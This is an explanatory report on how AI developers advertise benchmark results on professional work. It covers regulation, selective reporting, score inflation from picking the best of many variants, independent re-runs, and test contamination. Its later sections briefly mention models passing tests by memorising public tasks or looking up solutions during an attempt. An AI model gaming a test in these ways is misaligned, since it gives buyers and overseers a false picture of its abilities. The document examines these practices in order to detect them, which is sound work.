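The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main regulator of advertising in the United States, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its closest case to an occupation-level claim concerned DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The chief executive had said that the company aimed to replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI.

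The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* alleges that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, employed no lawyers to check their quality, and had not had its employees test most of the documents and advice. A customer who wanted to sue for assault supplied a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page demand letter. The website also displayed praise attributed to the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's article on a site for young writers.

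DoNotPay settled, and the FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The order requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). It also bars DoNotPay from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer or a provider of other professional services.

In its complaint, the FTC calls DoNotPay's claims "false or misleading or... not substantiated" when the company made them. The last part matters most for benchmarks, because the FTC only has to show that the company lacked proper evidence when it made the claim, not that the product is worse than a lawyer. In its replies to public comments, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the agency defined that evidence as competent, reliable and sufficient by the standards of the relevant field, considered alongside all other relevant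 evidence. One commenter wanted the order to require audits and testing before deployment, but the FTC declined.

OpenAI is in a much stronger position with its 83.0% than DoNotPay was, since it has a documented method for comparing its models with professionals. A challenge would have to argue that readers took the figure to mean more than OpenAI had tested, for instance that GPT-5.4 can do 83% of a lawyer's job. The requirement to consider all relevant evidence could also cause trouble for a developer that advertises one good result but has several bad ones. The DoNotPay case sets no obvious precedent for either argument, because it involved no testing to dispute.

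The order binds only DoNotPay, though it indicates what the FTC expects of others. DoNotPay's service was partly built on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the FTC held DoNotPay responsible because it had made the advertising claim. A start-up that builds a legal product on GPT-5.4 therefore shouldn't assume that OpenAI's score is enough to support the start-up's own advertising, particularly since changing the harness can change a score so much.

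By August 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC had cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but was still pursuing false statements about their capabilities. Mondaq reports that the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, but kept its focus on inflated claims. Its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was one of the five commissioners who approved the DoNotPay order. A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 deals with the accuracy of AI outputs, according to Inside Privacy (2026), so it does not change the rules for advertising a benchmark score.

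### Statements to investors

The law is stricter when a company sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before the sale. They need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

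Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can cover a launch page, even though the page is not a registration statement. The rule applies to misleading statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, wherever the company makes them and whether or not its shares are listed. Investors must show that the company intended to mislead or, in most courts, was reckless, so an honest mistake in a results table would not be enough.

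Selective disclosure is harder to challenge. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. A company breaches it by telling a half-truth, a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. A developer that quietly stops reporting a benchmark has probably not breached this rule, but one that tells investors its model "leads on professional work" while holding results that show the opposite would be at more risk.

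In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation over its claim that its AI voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-taking. People had to step in on the vast majority of orders handled by the company's own version of the system. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and finances.

### European advertising rules

European Union law is more explicit about test results. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers, bars traders from misleading them about "the results and material features of tests". A factually correct statement can still be misleading if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase. A headline of "83%" above a footnote on ties could in principle fall under that rule. Courts and authorities can also require the trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat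 the claim as false if the proof is inadequate.

A separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising protects businesses, which are most of the buyers of AI for professional work. If an advertisement identifies a competitor, the comparison must be objective and concern features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. This rule fits a launch table that compares one developer's model with another's. The weakest entries in such a table are results from internal tests with unpublished tasks, because a competitor can't verify them. A comparison with unnamed accountants or lawyers probably doesn't count as comparative advertising, so only the general ban on misleading claims applies. National courts and authorities enforce both directives, and outcomes can differ between countries.

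### AI transparency laws

The newer laws on AI transparency add little. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, covering such things as its intended uses. The largest developers must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. The Act prohibits materially false statements about that risk, but has no equivalent rule for false statements about how well a model does an accountant's job.

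Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers of the most powerful models must also include evaluation results in the technical file they keep for regulators. The Act doesn't require developers to test models on professional work or publish these documents. A developer that misstated an occupational score in the documentation might breach the Act, but the same misstatement in a press release would normally fall under advertising law.

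## Testing whether the published results are a favourable selection

A launch page shows only the results the developer chose to publish. Outsiders can't see the rest, but they can look for signs of selection in the public record without access to the model.

### Results that disappear

Anyone can use old launch pages to list the benchmarks reported with each release and see which ones later disappear. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) builds such a list from five releases, by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers, to decide which benchmarks to audit. Such a list should use one name for each test. "SWE-bench Verified" and "SWEBench-V" are the same test, for example, and listing them separately could make it look as if a developer had stopped reporting it. Different versions of a test should be listed separately.

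A missing result has several possible explanations. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, or on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Several leading models already exceed 90 on MMLU, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. But a developer may also drop a test because of its cost or because the score is unflattering.

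Comparing developers can help show why one of them dropped a test. If the test no longer separates models, most developers should drop it at about the same time, after scores have bunched near the top. Selection is more likely if one developer drops a test that its rivals still report, and outsiders then find that its new model trails theirs on it. GDPval, which OpenAI stopped reporting after GPT-5.5, is hard to judge this way because it was OpenAI's own test.

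### Empty cells

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They cover 49,865 of the 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, or 1.4%. Most of the gaps aren't evidence of selective reporting, because nobody needs every old or tiny model's score on every test. Counting missing scores is more useful in a small table of a few developers' newest models and the tests that at least one of those developers reports.

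For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs, only one party has reported results, so readers can rarely check a score against another source. That party is not always the developer, since much of the collection comes from independent leaderboards and testing software. Results that only the developer has reported are most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%), which test models that act over many steps, and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Reuel and colleagues give no separate figure for occupational tests, but many of the newer ones are agentic.

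Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairs for which both a developer and a third party had reported results. They checked whether each report gave the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Developers filled in 0.0% of these fields and third parties only 16.6%. Some of the gap may come from how records reach the database, because testing software logs settings automatically, while settings in a developer's footnote may never be entered.

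Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. This shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test. It isn't evidence that developers inflate their scores, because the 94 cases include differences in either direction and the threshold ignores random error.

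### Developers' scores against other people's

Epoch AI tested more directly whether published scores were inflated. It compared the scores developers published on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs of the same test. For each developer, it chose the best model it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
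| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But its own scores have standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a published score would have had to be off by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

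Comparing the models as a group gives a more precise answer. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Excluding that figure, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.0. The developers may have inflated their scores slightly or not at all, but an average inflation of more than about three points is unlikely, provided that Epoch AI's own runs were sound.

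This design can't detect when a developer reports its GPQA score accurately but withholds its results on three other tests. GPQA is also a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so a developer can adjust much less than in an occupational test with graders, reference files and a harness.

Other comparisons look worse for developers. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an MMLU score of 71.8% that Google reported for Gemini, where outside researchers measured 65.22%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which third parties often got substantially lower scores than developers, who frequently used non-standard prompts.

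Two runs can also differ because the model itself behaves differently from day to day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about 100 everyday tasks on leading models daily for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three models often swapped places.

### Advertised and unadvertised tests

If developers train towards the tests they advertise, or report only the tests that went well, their models should look stronger on those tests than on ones that developers never mention. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

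score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The study counted a benchmark as advertised if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, it used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left 9 advertised and 10 unadvertised ones. It then estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the frontier. When the benchmarks were split at random instead, gaps that large appeared about a fifth of the time (the average p-value was 0.22). The study found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise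 for the benchmarks they advertise or report them strategically.

With only 19 benchmarks, the study could easily miss a modest effect. Some design choices also work against finding one:

- One published score from one developer makes a benchmark "advertised" for everyone, so the comparison can't show that a particular developer hid a particular result.
- The researchers preferred models that were not heavily optimised for a single benchmark, and so left out some of the likeliest offenders.
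- If every developer gained equally from training towards a test, the equation would treat the test as easier. Adding the same amount to every C has the same effect on scores as subtracting it from D. The method can therefore detect optimisation only where some models gained more than others.

Both reassuring studies come from Epoch AI, which has financial ties to developers. Google DeepMind paid for the Rosetta Stone work, and two of its five authors work there. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, this became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's result. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and Ho and colleagues published their code so others can repeat the analysis.

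None of these studies looks at occupational tests alone. The 38 benchmarks do not include GDPval. They do include TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, but Ho and colleagues class it as unadvertised. A similar study of professional work would need perhaps twenty workplace tests, about half of them never mentioned by developers, with many of the same models tested on each.

### The best of many tries

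Selection can also happen within a single test. Publishing the best of several model variants inflates a score, just as publishing the best of several effort levels does. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average.

| Variants tried | Expected excess of the best score |
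|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

The first few tries add the most. The effect does not depend on the errors following a bell curve. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant scores x or less. If the variants' errors are independent, the chance that all N of them score x or less is F(x)ᴺ, and the best score exceeds an ordinary one on average by

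∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx

F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power makes it smaller. The integral is therefore positive whenever scores vary and the developer tries at least two variants.

In practice the variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 27 will score about 5.7 points above the average variant, half from better quality and half from luck. Rerunning the winner tends to remove the half that came from luck. Choosing the best variant is a sensible way to develop a model. The only problem is that the developer publishes the same score it used to choose.

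### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many unreleased variants there and publish only the best. The researchers sampled 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

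It is less clear how much Meta could have gained. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had picked the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimates that a developer that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The 11-point gain is about the size of Fable 5's narrow lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA.

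Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so their gap is ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer can exploit noise by picking the best score. Margins of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would start out about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues are right that the practice inflates scores, but the inflation from luck alone is probably much closer to Arena's figure than to 100 points.

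The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew they could submit them. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

For the Llama 4 launch, Meta submitted an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for a conversational style that voters like, to Arena's leaderboard but released a different version. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. The Decoder reported that Meta later acknowledged the customisation, and that the ordinary Maverick performed significantly worse on the site. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's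 former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Yet Maverick had passed Epoch AI's GPQA comparison, so an accurate score on one test is weak evidence that the same developer's other scores are accurate.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its September 2025 rules still let developers test several private variants and see the results privately, but marked a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived (LMArena, 2025). Under the April 2026 rules, a developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the versions differ (Arena, 2026). This addresses the Llama 4 substitution. Singh and colleagues had also wanted Arena to publish every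 variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants tested at once, for example to three. The September 2025 rules did neither.

Arena's defence that new votes wash out the luck doesn't apply to a test like GDPval, where the developer publishes one score and the luck stays in it. The amount of luck is smaller than the 2.4-point standard error for 220 tasks, because every variant does the same tasks and only the attempts and the graders' verdicts vary. If these account for half of the variance, as in the earlier calculation, the error for a model that scores 85% is

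√(0.064 / 1,980) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 points. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 1.1 points too high, which is more than half of GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4. There is no evidence that OpenAI picked its GDPval scores this way, and having experts grade 27 variants would cost more than $2 million. A developer could choose more cheaply with an automated grader. If the winner then did the tasks again for human experts, most of the luck would disappear from the published score.

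### Reporting standards and preregistration

All these checks work on what developers have already published, whereas reporting standards are meant to improve what they publish. The most developed standard for AI tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 items cover the test's relevance, the grading, the model's settings and scores, the human comparison and the conclusions. STREAM rates the reporting, not the test, so a developer could meet every item with a bad test.

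*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. On each report's best-documented test, Anthropic's at least partly met 11 of the 23 items that applied, OpenAI's 11 of 20 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. Seven items, including giving a sample question, were not met by any report on any test.

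One of their examples shows how the choice of test version can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which the model picked one answer from several. The test's creators recommend a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version they measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. They published the recommendation after OpenAI's report, so this is not evidence that OpenAI concealed the difference. But a low score suits a developer when the skill is dangerous, whereas for professional work a developer would prefer the version with the higher score or the bigger gain.

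Most of STREAM would carry over to occupational tests with little change, such as the items on graders, model versions and repeated runs. Others need translating:

| What STREAM asks for | Equivalent for an occupational test |
|---|---|
| The threat that the test is relevant to | The claim about the job, and the duties that the test leaves out |
| Results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out | The score below which the developer would not claim to match professionals |
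| How the developer recruited the human group, and how its test differed from the model's | The same, including the professionals' experience and the time they had |
| Confirmation by an independent body when details are too sensitive to publish | Confirmation by an outside tester when the tasks must stay private |

STREAM also calls for developers to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they see the results, so that readers can compare the plan with what they reported. None of the three reports stated what result would prove its conclusion wrong, and in Reuel and colleagues' collection the field for a link to a preregistered plan is empty for every benchmark.

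For occupational tests, the developer would register which tests it will run, the settings, the number of runs and the main score. After the release, it would publish a result for every test on the list. Readers could then tell a planned omission from a late one, and they would notice if a developer ran five effort levels and picked the best afterwards. Models often change in the last weeks before a launch, so the plan would have to allow changes, with a dated note explaining each one.

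Developers may not preregister their tests. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have rarely caught on, and McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write their reports on tight commercial schedules. A developer that does preregister could still run the tests privately first and register only those that went well. Preventing this would take an outside tester who keeps the plan and runs the model on tasks the developer has not seen.

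## Running the developer's test again

OpenAI published GDPval's 220 gold tasks with their reference files, so outside testers can run a new model on them without OpenAI's help. Artificial Analysis has done this since January 2026 with GDPval-AA, which only partly repeats the original test because it replaces the human graders with AI models. The GDPval-AA ratings in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table come from version 2, released in June.

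### How GDPval-AA works

Artificial Analysis runs every model once on each task, using the same harness, an open-source program called Stirrup. The model works on an isolated computer that holds the task's reference files, where it can run commands, search the web and open web pages. It has up to 250 turns, each consisting of one message and the commands that go with it. It can't ask questions, so it has to make assumptions and write them down. At the end it either submits its files or gives up and states why.

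An AI judge then receives the request, the reference files and the deliverables of two models, labelled A and B at random, and decides which is better or calls a tie. Since September, the judge for each comparison has been drawn from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software first pairs each model with a wide range of opponents, then mainly with models of similar strength, because close matches provide more information than lopsided ones.

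OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore supply the judges as well as some of the models being judged. Using judges from several developers limits the harm if one of them favours its own developer's style, but companies outside the panel have no judge that might favour them. The effect doesn't seem large. On the late-November leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models from Meta and Moonshot, neither of which supplies a judge, came second and third, about ten points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

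The shared harness, Stirrup, removes the differences in tools and prompts that make launch tables hard to interpret. But buyers don't use Stirrup, and a model that its developer has tuned for Codex or Claude Code may do better in those harnesses than in a neutral one.

### From verdicts to ratings

Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the formula predicts A's average score against B, with a win worth 1 and a tie worth ½:

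E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In July, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,747.8 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,759.6. The 11.8-point gap gives Sol a predicted score against Fable 5 of 1 / (1 + 10^(11.8/400)), or 48.3%. The same calculation for other models in OpenAI's table shows how large a gap has to be to matter much.

| GPT-5.6 Sol against | Opponent's rating | Sol's lead | Sol's predicted score |
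|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,759.6 | −11.8 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600.1 | 147.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,493.7 | 254.1 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,348.8 | 399.0 | 91% |

The gap between Sol and Fable 5 is very small. A tester would need about 3,300 head-to-head verdicts to distinguish a true win rate of 48.3% from 50%. GDPval-AA has only 220 pairs of deliverables for any two models, so most of those verdicts would be repeat judgments of the same pairs. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) also describes the two models' scores as similar.

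The leaderboard gives a 95% confidence interval for each rating. In late November the intervals of the top 15 entries ranged from ±18 to ±27 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 ± 26, and Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1,830 ± 27. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(26² + 27²), or about 37 points, which is larger than the 36-point gap. So the ratings of the first and sixth entries are not clearly different.

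### One model, four ratings

Fable 5's rating fell by about 200 points between June and September, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

| Date in 2026 | Scale | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Original | 1,932 |
| 16 June | Version 2 | 1,818 |
| 9 July | Version 2 | 1,759.6 |
| 1 September | Version 2 | about 1,723 |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2 with a new zero point, more turns and a panel of judges instead of a single judge. Since then, the ratings have changed mostly because Artificial Analysis fits each one relative to all the others, so they shift as new models join. From 16 June to 9 July, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 38 points. Fable 5 lost 58, so roughly two thirds of its fall probably came from a shift in the whole scale.

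On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853, which was 130 points above Fable 5 and so implies a rating of 1,723 for the older model. Fable 5's rating in June was 1,932. A journalist who compared that with the 1,853 would conclude that the new model was worse, although judges would have preferred its work about 68% of the time.

systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on the test, points out that the old and new scales were online at the same time in the summer. Claude Opus 4.8 stood at about 1,890 on one and 1,638 on the other. A GDPval-AA rating therefore needs its version and its date, and it is safest to compare only ratings from the same table.

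Artificial Analysis changed the calculation again in late September with version 2.1, which also estimates how reliable each judge is and gives less weight to erratic verdicts. Fable 5.1 dropped from 1,853 to 1,767 and Claude Opus 5 from 1,824 to 1,730, but their order stayed the same.

### What the re-run confirms

The wiki article includes a copy of the original-scale leaderboard from 1 July, with four models for which OpenAI had published expert-graded scores.

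| Model | OpenAI's GDPval (wins or ties) | GDPval-AA, original scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1,769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 1,674 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 1,753 |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1,294 |

In the re-run, GPT-5.5 was again the strongest of the four models, and the newer models were all far ahead of GPT-5. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 switched places. OpenAI had reported a 2.7-point lead for GPT-5.4, which is about one standard error. Artificial Analysis found Claude 79 Elo points ahead, which predicts that judges would prefer its work 61% of the time. That gap is larger than the error margins on the Elo scale. The harness, the effort settings or the AI judge could explain the difference, but a buyer choosing between these two models should still not rely on OpenAI's order.

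It is much harder to confirm whether the models match professionals. For a few months GDPval-AA seemed to offer a check, because version 2 set the level of human experts at 1,000. On that scale, the July ratings imply a score of 98.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol against the professionals, far above any figure OpenAI has claimed.

That prediction probably depends on few direct comparisons between Sol and the professionals, since the software mostly pairs models with others near their own rating. Elo instead estimates Sol's odds against the professionals by multiplying two other odds. Sol's rating gives it odds of 4.3 to 1 against GPT-5.5, which has odds of 17.1 to 1 against the professionals. The product is 74 to 1, or 98.7%. This multiplication is valid only if a single scale of strength accounts for the differences between all contestants. Suppose professionals always win on a tenth of the tasks because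 those tasks require something no model can do. Then no model can score above 90% against them, but comparisons between models would never reveal that limit, and the formula would still predict 98.7%.

Where the two methods can be compared, they disagree in both directions. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,493.7 predicts a score of 94% against professionals, but OpenAI's experts gave it 84.9% even with ties counted in full. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 962.3, just below the human level, predicts 45%, but OpenAI had reported 67.3%. Ties could explain that difference only if they made up about 45% of Gemini's comparisons, and the highest share in OpenAI's published results is 21%.

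Version 2.1 dropped the human reference point, and Artificial Analysis now fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. Checking OpenAI's 83.0% would require hiring professionals again to compare GPT-5.4's work with the human deliverables.

### Public tasks and contamination

A re-run can't detect contamination. If a developer has trained its model on the 220 public tasks, the model will do well on them both in OpenAI's own run and in a re-run using Stirrup, and the matching results will look like confirmation.

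SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, is the best-known case of a public test becoming less useful over time. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers used it in most of their launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the test was increasingly contaminated, as models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and recommended a different test.

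Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the full 500 (16%), had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If fair attempts nearly always fail on the 82 faulty problems, the highest score a model can fairly reach is about 84%, so the slowdown may have had little to do with the models' ability. A score well above 84% would be suspicious, because the easiest way to pass a faulty test is to know what it expects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

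GDPval has no hidden answer key to memorise, which gives it some protection against contamination. A developer could still train on the public tasks and use an automated grader to improve the results. It might also train on them by accident, if copies end up in the web pages it collects. GDPval-AA's ranking agrees closely with that of ORQA, a separate test. This suggests that contamination had not distorted GDPval-AA much for the eleven models compared, which don't include the newest ones.

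Artificial Analysis has been moving away from public tasks in its Intelligence Index, the average it publishes across several tests. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make the index harder for developers to game. It cut the weight of GDPval-AA, which it lists as a public test, from 20% in June to 10% in September, and removed the test in October. The company's version history gives no reason for the removal, but the most likely one is that GDPval-AA has no private tasks.

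Keeping tasks private does not stop a model from finding an answer during the test. Testers can catch this by reading the transcript, the record of every command, search and message in an attempt. For FrontierCode, a coding test, Artificial Analysis runs a scanner over the transcripts and gives zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the solution. It does not mention such a scan in its description of GDPval-AA, where models have a web browser and the tasks are online. A scan could look for searches that repeat the task's wording, or for visits to the page where OpenAI hosts the dataset. Removing internet access is simpler, and Artificial Analysis does that in its private tests of office and legal work. But this makes the tests less like the jobs of accountants and lawyers, who can look things up.

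### Getting hold of the model

A tester who wants to publish on launch day needs the model before the public has it. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6. Early access helps readers, because most news coverage appears on launch day and would otherwise contain only the developer's numbers. But the developer decides who gets access, for how long and to which version. A tester may also worry about losing the next invitation, though Artificial Analysis still reported on launch day that GPT-5.6 Sol came second to Fable 5.

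Repeating part of the test on the public version after launch would cost little and would show whether customers got the same model the developer tested. This is worth checking because the Llama 4 model Meta entered on Chatbot Arena was different from the one it released.

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers therefore could not evaluate it. Developers also withdraw models after releasing them. When Artificial Analysis revised its index on 16 June, Fable 5 led with 60 points, but Anthropic had withdrawn it, so the best available model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. An article that month about what AI could do at work would have needed a different number from one about what an employer could buy.

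The terms of access can also deter testers. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it store requests and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, because its private puzzles would have been stored on Anthropic's servers.

### Scoring the model or the product

When Fable 5's safeguards block a request or pass it to an older model, testers have to choose between scoring Fable 5 itself, which means separating out the answers it did not write, and scoring the product as a customer would experience it.

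On GDPval-AA the choice barely matters. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 passed 2% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which is four or five of the 220. The July ratings give a rough idea of the effect. Fable 5's predicted score against Sol was 51.7%, while Opus 4.8's was 29.9%. If Opus 4.8 wrote 2% of the deliverables, then Fable 5 alone would have scored x, where

0.98x + 0.02 × 29.9% = 51.7%

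which gives 52.1%. In Elo terms that is about three points, far less than the margin of error.

The share of tasks that went to the older model was higher on other tests. It was about 8% across the whole Intelligence Index, where most of those tasks were science questions, and higher still on Agents' Last Exam. Averages can hide large effects on particular subjects. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, its overall index for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell sharply.

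The product score is more useful to an employer because it describes what the staff will get. But it can quickly go out of date, since Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time without changing the model's name. An official who wants to know how the technology could affect an occupation in a year or two needs the model score more, because a competitor may offer the same ability without the restrictions. For an unreleased version such as Mythos 5, that score can come only from the developer or someone the developer has given access. Artificial Analysis now marks the affected entries on its leaderboard "Default Fallback", so readers can tell which kind of score they are looking at.

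### What makes a tester independent

To judge how independent a third-party result is, readers need to know who paid for the test, who could see the tasks and who could have stopped publication.

OpenAI's deal with Epoch AI over FrontierMath gave OpenAI access to most of the problems it had paid for. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy testing. They offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and their argument doesn't depend on it having done so. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and the mathematicians and readers who trusted the score didn't know it had made one.

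Someone has to cover the cost of testing, so payment alone doesn't make a result worthless, and whether it is disclosed matters more. Artificial Analysis states in its July and September announcements that it "supported" OpenAI and Anthropic with evaluations before release, but not whether they paid. It has also launched a benchmark of office work with Google DeepMind, whose models appear on its leaderboards. Nothing suggests that these relationships changed a score, but a sentence disclosing any payments would let readers judge for themselves.

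Letting companies withdraw their products from a comparison can distort it even if every published score is correct. Vals AI tested several companies' legal software for its 2025 Vals Legal AI Report and let them withdraw before it came out. LexisNexis withdrew its product from the part of the study that Vals AI published. Companies are probably more willing to take part on those terms, and a report with a few volunteers is better than no report. But if products with poor results are the most likely to be withdrawn, the remaining ones make legal AI look better than it is. Listing every withdrawal, as Vals AI did with LexisNexis, makes readers less likely to be misled.

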